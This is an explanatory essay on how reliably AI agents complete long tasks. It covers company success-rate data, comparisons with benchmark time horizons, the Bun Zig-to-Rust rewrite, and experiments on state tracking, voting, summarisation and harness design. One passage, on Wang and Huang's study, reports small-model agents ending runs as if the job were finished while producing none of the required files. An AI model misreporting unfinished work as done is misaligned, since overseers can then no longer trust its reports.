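Companies that use agents every day have evidence that benchmarks can't provide. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the result, but a colleague's request may leave out much of the necessary information. OpenAI and Google have started to publish how often their agents complete such requests, and the tasks their agents finish reliably are far shorter than METR's time horizons would suggest.

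### How OpenAI measures success

In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether a coding agent did what a researcher asked, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

The September figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could change the success rate substantially. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

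Whether a success may include human help matters even more. Over the six months before the September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so the announcement doesn't mean that an agent can usually be left alone for that long.

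On November 18, OpenAI published newer figures in a follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these numbers don't continue the September series.

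METR's curve can convert these figures into rough time horizons. If the two bands stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon (the length of task that agents finish half the time) grew about two and a half times, from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% values are less certain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the table.

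Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

A change in the mix of tasks could therefore look like an improvement in the agents. At the rates above, agents would complete 30% of a group of tasks that was 10% monitoring and 90% the harder kind of coding. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring and its share rose to 40%, the success rate would rise to 47% with no change in the agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

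The bias could also go the other way, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If researchers also began giving agents messier work within each length band, OpenAI's figures understate how much the agents improved.

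### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In November 2026, Naam compared company data like these with the time horizons predicted from benchmark results. He took models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converted them to METR time horizons. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's, which he took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, gave horizons 111 and 114 times longer.

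Naam also estimated that the best models available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. He attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks that a machine can mark, which favors clear-cut work over office work.

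His 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's October table, so the low figure for OpenAI is plausible. Critics have mainly questioned whether the comparison is fair.

The index may not be the right basis for predicting time horizons, because a model can raise its score by getting better at short mathematics questions, which needn't help it with a day of programming. METR's direct measurements suggest that Naam's highest prediction is too high. In tests published in November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of recent models at about a working week. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio would give the recent models an 80% horizon of about seven hours, not 26.7. But seven hours is still about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so this objection weakens the ratios of 133 and 177 much more than the ratio of 33.

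Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. This objection too applies mainly to the larger ratios, which compare each company's results with the best models from any developer. It applies less to the ratios of 33 and 41, which use predictions matched to the models behind the company data.

Anthropic has published less detailed data of this kind. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the figure is a share of work rather than a success rate, it can't be converted into a time horizon.

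The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some requests at work can't succeed, because the idea is wrong, a file no longer exists or nobody has said what the result should be. If a share *m* of tasks is impossible, then

*observed success = (1 − m) × success on possible tasks*

To reach 80% overall, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible tasks when *m* is 15% and all of them when *m* is 20%, so at 20% even an excellent agent has no 80% horizon. The next table shows the effect on an agent whose success declines with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's tests, assuming that impossible tasks are equally common at every length.

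| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 40 | 1.8 |

Impossible tasks could thus explain much of the gap at 80% success, which makes Naam's comparison at that level fragile, but they explain little of the gap at 50%. A working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures, and the gap would still be about tenfold even if 19% of requests were impossible.

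Part of that remainder may come from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR mostly measures or estimates how long a task takes people who are new to it. OpenAI's estimates for the same task would be shorter if they assume a researcher who already knows the company's code. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so Naam is probably right that agents do much worse at ordinary research work than at benchmark tasks of the same length, though his larger ratios exaggerate the gap. Such a gap supports the modest coherence view.

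### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some jobs that agents completed in 2026 seem incompatible with a horizon of 12 minutes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Agents running Claude rewrote it in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them.

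Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that such projects tend to overrun because other programmers keep adding features to the old version, and the new one has to catch up. A job planned for nine months can take more than two years. In a rewrite that takes 11 days, programmers have little time to add features to the old version.

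The agents made many mistakes before they managed this. At one stage, the compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, reported more than 16,000 errors, and the new program couldn't print its version number. Even if the agents had written each line correctly 99.999% of the time, the whole program would have been correct only about once in 200 tries if they had never fixed anything.

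The job was feasible because other software could find most of the errors. Rust's compiler rejects code that might use a piece of memory after the program has released it, a common source of crashes. Once the code compiles, existing tests can check its behavior, and the old program shows what that behavior should be. An agent can therefore discover that something is wrong without remembering everything it has done.

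Sumner also prepared the work carefully. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which strongly favors the rewrite, lists a written porting guide, an analysis of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, and a trial run on three files. The guide and the analysis results were stored in files, so agents working separately could follow the same decisions without any of them having to keep those decisions in its context window.

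*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's change history, describes how the work was checked. The agents had to get each of 96 packages to compile, with about 5,600 lines of the original program per package. During the first three days, agents working in parallel read compiler errors from a shared log. Agents on separate branches of the code repeated their work until it met a set condition, and the method of checking changed twice as the program grew. The developer Willison (2026) also mentions adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the work.

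All this checking used a lot of computing power. According to figures Willison quotes, the agents produced 690 million tokens of output, or nearly 1,300 for every line of the original program. A line of code usually takes a few dozen tokens at most, so most of the output must have been reasoning, discarded attempts and repairs. At Anthropic's list prices, the whole job would have cost about $165,000.

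Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed a difference other than a slightly faster start on Linux. Tests can still miss faults, but this use is better evidence that the Rust version works than a passing test suite alone.

The rewrite is compatible with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI counted how often an agent finished a task with nobody stepping in, while Bun's agents had a supervisor who knew the program thoroughly and software that could reject bad work thousands of times a day. Such a system can finish a very long job even if each agent works reliably for only a few minutes at a time.

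Research often has no such check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others the next day. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### Why published successes mislead

The Bun rewrite shows that agents can complete a job of this size, but not how often they succeed. While the work was under way, Sumner thought it very likely that the team would throw all the code away. If it had, there would probably have been no detailed account of the work and little discussion of it. If 50 companies tried a similar rewrite and only the five that succeeded wrote about it, readers would see only the five successes.

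The project was also unusually well suited to agents. It had a finished program to copy, a strict compiler, and a supervisor who could use as many tokens as he liked because he worked at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic had an interest in a good result, but the working program is public, so others can check it.

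OpenAI's data are more useful for estimating a success rate because they include failures, but the sample is still selective because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. According to the September post, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. People still decided what a project should achieve and when to change direction, so the data contain little evidence about whether an agent could keep a whole research project on course.

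### What a recorded failure leaves open

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a test run faster, and after two hours the agent returns something useless. The agent may have forgotten a setting it found in the first ten minutes. It may never have known how the company stores its data. Or the researcher may have written "faster" when they meant "cheaper". All three lower the success rate by the same amount, but only the first, a loss of state, is a failure of coherence.

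Interventions are just as ambiguous, because a person who steps in might be reminding the agent of its goal, supplying a password or explaining what the request meant. Poor research judgment may be another cause of disappointing work. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

To find the cause of a failure, a researcher would have to rerun the task from a saved copy with one thing changed. If the agent succeeds after receiving a correct summary of its earlier work, it had probably lost track of that work. If it succeeds only after the researcher rewrites the request, the original wording probably caused the failure. Each version would need several runs, because an agent may succeed on a second try even when nothing has changed.

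The effect of model size is even harder to isolate. Between March and October, OpenAI's researchers got new models and changed how they used them. The company says that shifts to more expensive models and changes in model behavior and harnesses may all have contributed to the rising value of agent use. Any of these could also have affected success. Neither the published success rates nor the Bun rewrite compares a smaller model with a larger one with everything else held equal.

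## Ways to improve coherence without a larger model

Researchers can test whether anything besides scale affects coherence by keeping a model's size fixed and changing something else. They have given models the correct state, broken tasks into tiny steps, summarised long contexts and changed the training. A gain from any of these is evidence that scale isn't the only factor, but it doesn't show that scale has no effect.

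### Perfect help with one skill

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, asked how much better an agent would do if it had one skill perfectly. They built three games in which a program always knows the correct state and the best next move:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes items from a list until it matches a target. Each removal shifts the positions of later items, and the agent can't go back to earlier ones.
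- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching tree for a particular value, looking at the children of one node at a time.
- In GridWorld, the agent crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding holes.

Before each move, the program could give the agent a hint about what to do next, an accurate statement of the current state, or both. Once it had given the state, it could also delete the earlier history. The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their reasoning mode was off, but they still wrote a short explanation before each move. The parameters and the games stayed the same, and only the text in the context changed. (This included the worked examples in the prompt, which had to match the kind of help.)

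The help raised success in most cases. Without it, small errors added up, and more than 60% of the moves could be optimal even where almost no run succeeded. Knowing the state helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored, and made little difference in GridWorld.

Larger models did better in every game, which left them less room to improve. To compare sizes fairly, Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks, so that all sizes succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. On these matched tasks, larger models tended to gain more from being given the state, while planning hints helped all sizes about equally. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion.

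The paper doesn't explain why larger models gained more from the state. The matching may be one reason, because a longer task gives a model more chances to lose track of the state. Larger models may also be better at using correct information. Either way, the larger models still had trouble tracking state, which counts against the strong scale view, at least for models of this size working without their reasoning mode.

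### Carrying state through 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model compute MD5 while keeping track of the state itself. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code by scrambling four large numbers over 64 rounds. One wrong digit along the way gives a completely different code, so a model can't guess the answer.

The researchers wrote out the procedure in the prompt and provided tools that did the arithmetic exactly. In each round, the model called three tools to get one new number. It then had to put this number in the right place, move the other three along and copy all four correctly into later calls. With two calls to start and two to finish, the 64 rounds took 2 + 64 × 3 + 2 = 196 calls.

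The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 117 billion parameters, of which it uses about 5.5 billion for each token. Pai and Xian ran it through two hosting companies:

| Host | Correct code | Wrong code | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 21 | 13 | 71 |
| Groq | 0 | 2 | 71 |

The paper reports a 62% success rate on Fireworks, excluding runs that produced no code. Counting every run, the rate is 20%. The fair figure is probably between the two, because the excluded runs include both real failures and runs the researchers abandoned during development. By the step-horizon formula, 62% implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%, and 20% implies about 99.2%.

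Success depended mainly on whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning on each turn. Some hosts pass this reasoning back to the model and others reject it. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same words into the model's visible replies didn't help, so the reasoning seems to help only in the place where it normally appears. Runs therefore went from almost never succeeding to succeeding often because of a software setting, with no change to the model's parameters.

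Reasoning models did well in the running-sum experiments even though the software deleted their earlier reasoning, because each visible reply contained the whole state. In the MD5 task, however, each round's tools return only one new number, so a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the new order of all four again.

In a harder version, a second copy of the same model replaced the tools. It did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer, which removed most of the arithmetic errors. Even when the researchers corrected the rest, runs still failed if the first copy had made a mistake with the state, typically by putting the four numbers in the wrong order, leaving out or repeating a call, or stopping early. In seven long runs, all of which failed, the first copy skipped from round 39 to round 48.

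### A million steps, one at a time

MAKER, the voting system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, required the model to carry almost no state. Its task was the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

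MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't do long reasoning. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with one move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. The software threw out any reply over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more likely to be wrong. It repeated each step until one answer led by three votes.

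Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, all wrong answers agree with each other, and the software waits for a lead of *k* votes. The chance of completing *s* steps without an error is

*P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)*

With a step accuracy of 99.9%, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | effectively zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
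| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 steps twice, the model never got the same step wrong twice. Still, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. A task with many such steps would need more than simple repetition, and the paper suggests rewording the prompt between attempts.

Voting works here because each step is tiny. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same step accuracy, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely correct, so a vote would rarely include two matching correct replies.

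Smaller models without reasoning had error rates similar to those of reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini with voting cost much less.

### Whether the success belongs to the model

The MD5 experiment and MAKER divided the work differently:

| Part of the work | MD5 with exact tools | MAKER |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method | Researchers | Researchers |
| Carrying out a step | Tools did the arithmetic, the model did the rest | Model |
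| Carrying the state to the next step | Model | Software |
| Catching errors | Nothing outside the model | Software |

The MD5 result is therefore better evidence that a model can track state over a long task. In MAKER, the model only had to update the state once per call and could forget everything afterwards, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can stay on course for a million steps. The paper distinguishes *execution*, which it tested, from *insight* (the ability to work out a strategy), which it didn't. It also notes that a conventional program can solve the puzzle.

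The system needs both a model that is usually right and a harness that stores the state and catches mistakes. If the model is usually wrong, voting can make the system even less accurate. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the success between the model and the harness, and researchers can only measure how the results change when they replace one and keep the other.

It is also unclear how much ordinary work people can divide this way. The Towers of Hanoi has an obvious smallest step, and the next move depends only on the current position. Someone debugging a large program may not know the steps until the work is nearly finished.

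### Replacing a long context with a summary

When the current state isn't so obvious, a summary can replace the history. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 64 multiplications to do in order. By the end of the list, it was getting fewer than 5% right, although no problem depended on an earlier one.

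The team then cut off the model's reasoning every 2,048 tokens and had it continue from the original question and at most 256 tokens of carried-over text. The solver's parameters and its total budget of 49,152 tokens stayed the same. Only the carried-over text varied:

| What the model kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything, with no cuts | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens of its reasoning | 74.0% |
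| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of its place in the list, in place of the summary | 87.5% |

Most of the gain came from shortening the context. The rest seems to come from knowing which problems were done. This information appeared in 90.0% of the trained summaries, compared with 51.8% of the untrained ones.

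Cao and Xie trained the summarising model by rewarding summaries that led the solver to continue much as it would have with its full history, so the training needed no correct answers. However, the summariser in this test had 4 billion parameters, so the last part of the improvement relied on a model larger than the solver. Copying the last 256 tokens added 27 percentage points without a second model.

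With a budget of 32,000 tokens, cuts and trained summaries raised a 4-billion-parameter solver's score on 220 competition mathematics problems from 40.4% to 46.5%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter solver's score from 16.1% to 19.0%. With 128,000 tokens, the gains grew to 8.0 and 4.0 percentage points.

Poor summaries can lower accuracy. On the logic puzzle Futoshiki, untrained summaries lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's accuracy from 45.2% to 34.2%, while trained ones raised it slightly, to 46.1%. This may help explain why a shorter history improved running sums but made Mittal's account-balance tasks harder, since shortening the history should help only if it preserves the necessary state. Lost state can't be the whole explanation, though, because deleting the history hurt the larger models in *LUMINA* even when they had the correct state.

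### Training on shorter tasks

Developers can also change a model's parameters without adding more. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how the length of training tasks affects what an agent learns. The tasks used the same rules and reasoning and differed only in how many actions they required. Increasing the length alone made training unstable. An agent is less likely to complete a long task by chance, and when it fails, it is harder to tell which action caused the failure.

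A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get the right final result on 33% of five-step tasks but only 1.2% of 20-step tasks. If training rewards only right final results, the model has very few successes to learn from on the longer tasks. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the number of tries needed for each improvement grows exponentially with the length of the task. Training on short chains first and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth.

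Kim and colleagues instead reduced the number of decisions an agent has to make, either by letting it use actions that combine several steps or by dividing the task into smaller goals. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training.

Skills learned on short tasks don't always transfer to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate correct solutions to four-step tasks. The model completed every four-step task but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Compounding errors weren't the only cause, because even when given a correct history, the model chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in 16-step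 tasks. Training directly on the longer tasks worked better. The longer tasks also contained more accumulated material, so their length may not be the only reason the skill didn't transfer.

### Ten days without forgetting

In the Salesforce AI Research paper *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's ability to continue long work without forgetting is a property of its harness. A week-long project will outlast the model's context window, the computer process that runs the agent and the periods when a person is watching, so anything the agent needs later has to be stored elsewhere.

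In their system, a timer regularly starts a new session of the main agent. The session reads its instructions and the current state from files, makes decisions, delegates the detailed work to other sessions and updates the files. The harness doesn't let the session end until it has saved its state. A separate reviewer, which hasn't seen the conversation, looks for faults in plans and results.

The system spent ten days reproducing a published result about reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. The main agent woke 211 times and lost its context 47 times, but resumed the project from its files each time. It ran about 40 experiments, and the published result held up. It referred 25 matters to the person.

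Some of the harness's rules were responses to failures. After one session stopped while its job was still running, the system added a warning to every worker's instructions. When the same thing happened again, a new rule in the harness prevented workers from stopping early, and the problem did not return, without any change to a model's parameters.

The argument is convincing about storage, because only something outside the model can preserve the project's state if the agent's parameters stay fixed and its context disappears. But a model still has to decide what to write down, notice when a file is wrong and act sensibly on what it reads. Nijkamp and colleagues ran no comparison with a weaker main agent or without the files, so the campaign can't show how much the harness contributed. They call the campaign "an existence proof rather than a benchmark".

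### Whether weak models gain less

Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. On coding tasks, at least, the choice of harness can matter about as much as the choice among recent models. In public results on SWE-bench Verified, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Model*) found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harnesses for the same model, and a gap of 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness.

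Some studies find that a good harness helps strong models more than weak ones, which suggests that the harness alone does not determine coherence. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before the experiment that better models would depend less on the harness. This held only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses, and the choice of harness changed its accuracy by as much as 28 points.

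*Harness-Zero* (2026) had a second copy of each model review and correct the first copy's actions. Compared with a harness made of ordinary code, this raised success by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It lowered success by 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the four. The Qwen model replaced 66% of the actions it reviewed and did more harm than good.

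Hu and colleagues report that on software repairs, replacing a minimal harness with the more elaborate OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. On more open-ended programming, however, only the more capable models could reliably use a complex harness.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, found that the choice of harness had large effects on models with only 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. They ran 18 tasks with five harnesses, including one they had designed for small models. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the agent produced none of the required files, and 85 of these runs ended normally, as if the agent had finished the job. The share of runs without any required files ranged from 6% with their own harness to 69% with the worst.

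The main feature of Wang and Huang's harness, a set of checks it runs before accepting that a task is done, made no clear difference to average scores. A simple rule against repeating the same action mattered far more: removing it lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang say that four model sizes are too few to tell whether a harness helps more or less as models grow.

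A harness can help a small model outperform a larger one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically designed harness beat GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks. Because only the smaller model had a harness, the experiment doesn't show which model would have gained more from one. The paper presents its method as a way to transfer ability from strong models to weak ones, so the small model's results may partly reflect a stronger model's abilities.

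Whether a larger or smaller model gains more can also depend on how researchers measure the gain. In Cao and Xie's mathematics tests, the larger solver gained 6.1 points and the smaller one 2.9. Relative to their starting scores, though, the smaller solver improved slightly more, 18% compared with 15%. The two solvers also had different summarisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

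Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of help given. Software that stores the state, does arithmetic or blocks repeated actions takes work away from the model, so even a weak model can benefit. Planning, delegating and reviewing give the model more decisions to make, and a weak model may make them badly. With a small model, it is therefore probably better to try a rule against repeated commands before adding a team of subagents.
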